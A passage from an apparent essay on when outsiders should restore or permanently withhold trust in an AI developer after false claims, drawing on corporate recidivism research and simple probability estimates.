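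People may come to trust some of a developer's claims again sooner than others. Customers might accept its benchmark scores after a year of accurate ones, but wait until it has kept several safety commitments before relying on a new one. A business can also limit its risk by signing a monthly contract before an annual one.

### When to withhold trust for good

One breach is a poor reason to distrust a company permanently. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time. Many companies broke the law occasionally, some often and others never. Some companies' behavior also changed over time.

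Kluin and colleagues suggest looking at the kinds of offence as well as the number. A company that keeps breaking the same type of rule may lack a particular skill, while one that breaks many types is more likely to have a problem with its culture or structure. For example, an AI developer that has published three wrong benchmark scores may need better testers, but one that has published an inflated score, broken a promise of outside testing and misdescribed a safety incident will need more than better testers.

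*Trumping Recidivism* (Oded, 2018) describes a 2017 policy under which US prosecutors offered leniency to companies that reported their own foreign bribery, cooperated and fixed the problem, but excluded companies that had offended before. The exclusion gives companies more reason not to offend again, but it also gives a repeat offender that discovers another bribe less reason to report it. Customers who vow never to believe a developer again create the same problem, because the developer then gains nothing from telling them the truth.

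They can avoid this by refusing to take the developer's word while still accepting claims that outsiders have checked. Refusing is reasonable if the developer lies again after promising to reform, or refuses every check that could expose a lie. In the example, a second deliberate lie would reduce the outsider's belief from 7% to about 0.2%, and it would take a dozen clean releases to bring it back to 80%. Even then, the refusal should last only as long as the same people run the developer under the same incentives. If its owners replace those people and open the records, outsiders have new managers to judge.

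For some claims, nobody should rely on a developer's word alone, however good its record. If trusting a false claim about a dangerous model could do a thousand times as much harm as trusting a true one would do good, an outsider would need to be 99.9% sure the claim was true before relying on it. A clean record would need about 3,000 checked claims to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence, and no developer will make that many claims of this kind.
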